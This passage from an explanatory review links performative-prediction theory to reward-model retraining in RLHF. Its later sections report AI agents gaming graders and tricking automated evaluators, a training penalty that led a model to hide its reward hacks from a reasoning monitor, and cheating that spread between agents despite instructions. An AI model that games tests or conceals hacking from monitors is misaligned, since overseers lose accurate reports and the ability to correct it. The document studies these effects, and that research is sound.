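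The results also depended on the policy's starting weights. Restarting from the initial policy every round was the most reliable choice, and it also makes D(θ) well defined. When each round instead continued from the last policy, the answers depended on every earlier reward model, as in the stateful version of the framework. Policies that had overoptimized in this setting often failed to recover. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold score did not rise above zero, even though the reward model was new. Starting from a blend of old and new weights steadily improved results on average, but the worst cases still did not recover.

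Retraining is necessary because the policy's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the combination of this shift and a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), continually adapting the reward model to the policy's current answers led to faster learning and better results on new prompts.

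Some systems determine their own training data without a separate reward model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats a router, which selects the language model that answers each prompt, as the deployed model θ. The router's choices determine which answers its developers can learn from. Because an error in one round changes the data for the next, ordinary confidence regions can fail to contain the stable router far more often than they should. The theory assumes a finite ε and a strongly convex loss.

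### When the policy changes its environment

The roles can also be reversed, so that the policy is the deployed model and everything else is the environment that responds. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), a policy π can change both its rewards and its transitions (the chances of moving from one state to another). For example, pedestrians may behave differently once self-driving cars are on the road. "Stable" and "optimal" mean the same as before, with reward in place of loss.

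In one of their examples, adapted here with numbers, a policy plays action A with probability p and action B otherwise. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2p for A and 0.5 + 0.2p for B. Always playing B is stable and yields a reward of 0.5. Playing A a quarter of the time yields an average of 0.525, because it raises the reward for B. But this policy is not stable, since B then has a higher reward than A.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the policy and the penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions is strong enough. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, their condition requires a penalty weight of about 76,000. If there are two actions and no reward exceeds 1, the total reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 190,000. The theorem then guarantees convergence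 to a policy that the rewards barely affect. Weaker penalties may also work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Later, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed the goal from finding a stable policy to finding the optimal one, and *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allowed some of the retraining data to be corrupted.

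Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether choosing randomly among policies removes the need for finite sensitivity, as it does in performative prediction. The answer depends on whether the test of stability is local or global. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after two correct choices in a row, and its policy gets both wrong. Correcting only the first choice gains nothing, and the agent never reaches the second. The policy therefore passes the local test, which weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, but fails the global test, which compares the policy with every complete alternative.

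Mandal proved that some mixture always comes close to passing the local test, even if the environment responds in jumps. In at least one environment, however, every mixture fails the global test by at least a fixed amount. If there is a limit on how much policies can change the transitions, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to that limit.

In reward-model training, only the rewards change. The transitions stay fixed, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. The limit is then zero, and some mixture comes as close as desired to global stability. But Mandal's method adjusts the policy separately in every state, and a language model has a different state for every possible text. An agent that acts on the internet or works with other agents may also change its transitions.

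### Adversarial effects since 2022

The models that Gao and colleagues used were too weak to manipulate their evaluators, but this is no longer true of the strongest models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an independent report on about 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The agents found ways around the problems, some of which were impossible, and tried to trick an automated evaluator into accepting the results.

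In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* adds that the agents who objected checked proofs and warned others through the same message channels the cheaters used.

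The researchers did not measure a distribution map in either case, because they did not compare responses to different rules. Two other findings from 2026 test the framework more directly.

### A penalty that changed the report

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The paper uses this example to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

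*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During this small run, which was not part of any production model, the use of hacking-related words fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, total hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the hacks the model mentioned would have recorded a fall from 89 to 80.

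This is the same problem as the two worlds with the same test scores. Here, the written reasoning is the measure and the actual behaviour is the goal. Google could see the difference between the two because it also examined the solutions.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, but it does not show that the penalty caused the additional hacking, which might have increased during training anyway.

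### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could not pass it. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete.

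In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups.

A single distribution map therefore cannot describe both groups. The stateful version can, if the state includes the earlier submissions. But its convergence theorem requires differences between two populations to shrink from one round to the next, and Vaid's results suggest that they can grow. When agents saw six honest teammates whose programs had failed the test, 14% cheated. In another experiment with the same model, one of the six teammates was a cheater, and 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated. Raising the share of cheaters among the teammates by 17 percentage points thus raised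 the share of agents who cheated by about 62 points, or 3.7 times as much, while the theorem requires a factor below ½. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments.

Correcting the measure after the fact only partly reduced cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that passes the test, whatever its label. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was accepted (20% of agents cheated) than afterwards (82%).

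Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating persisted more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

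The cheating did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.
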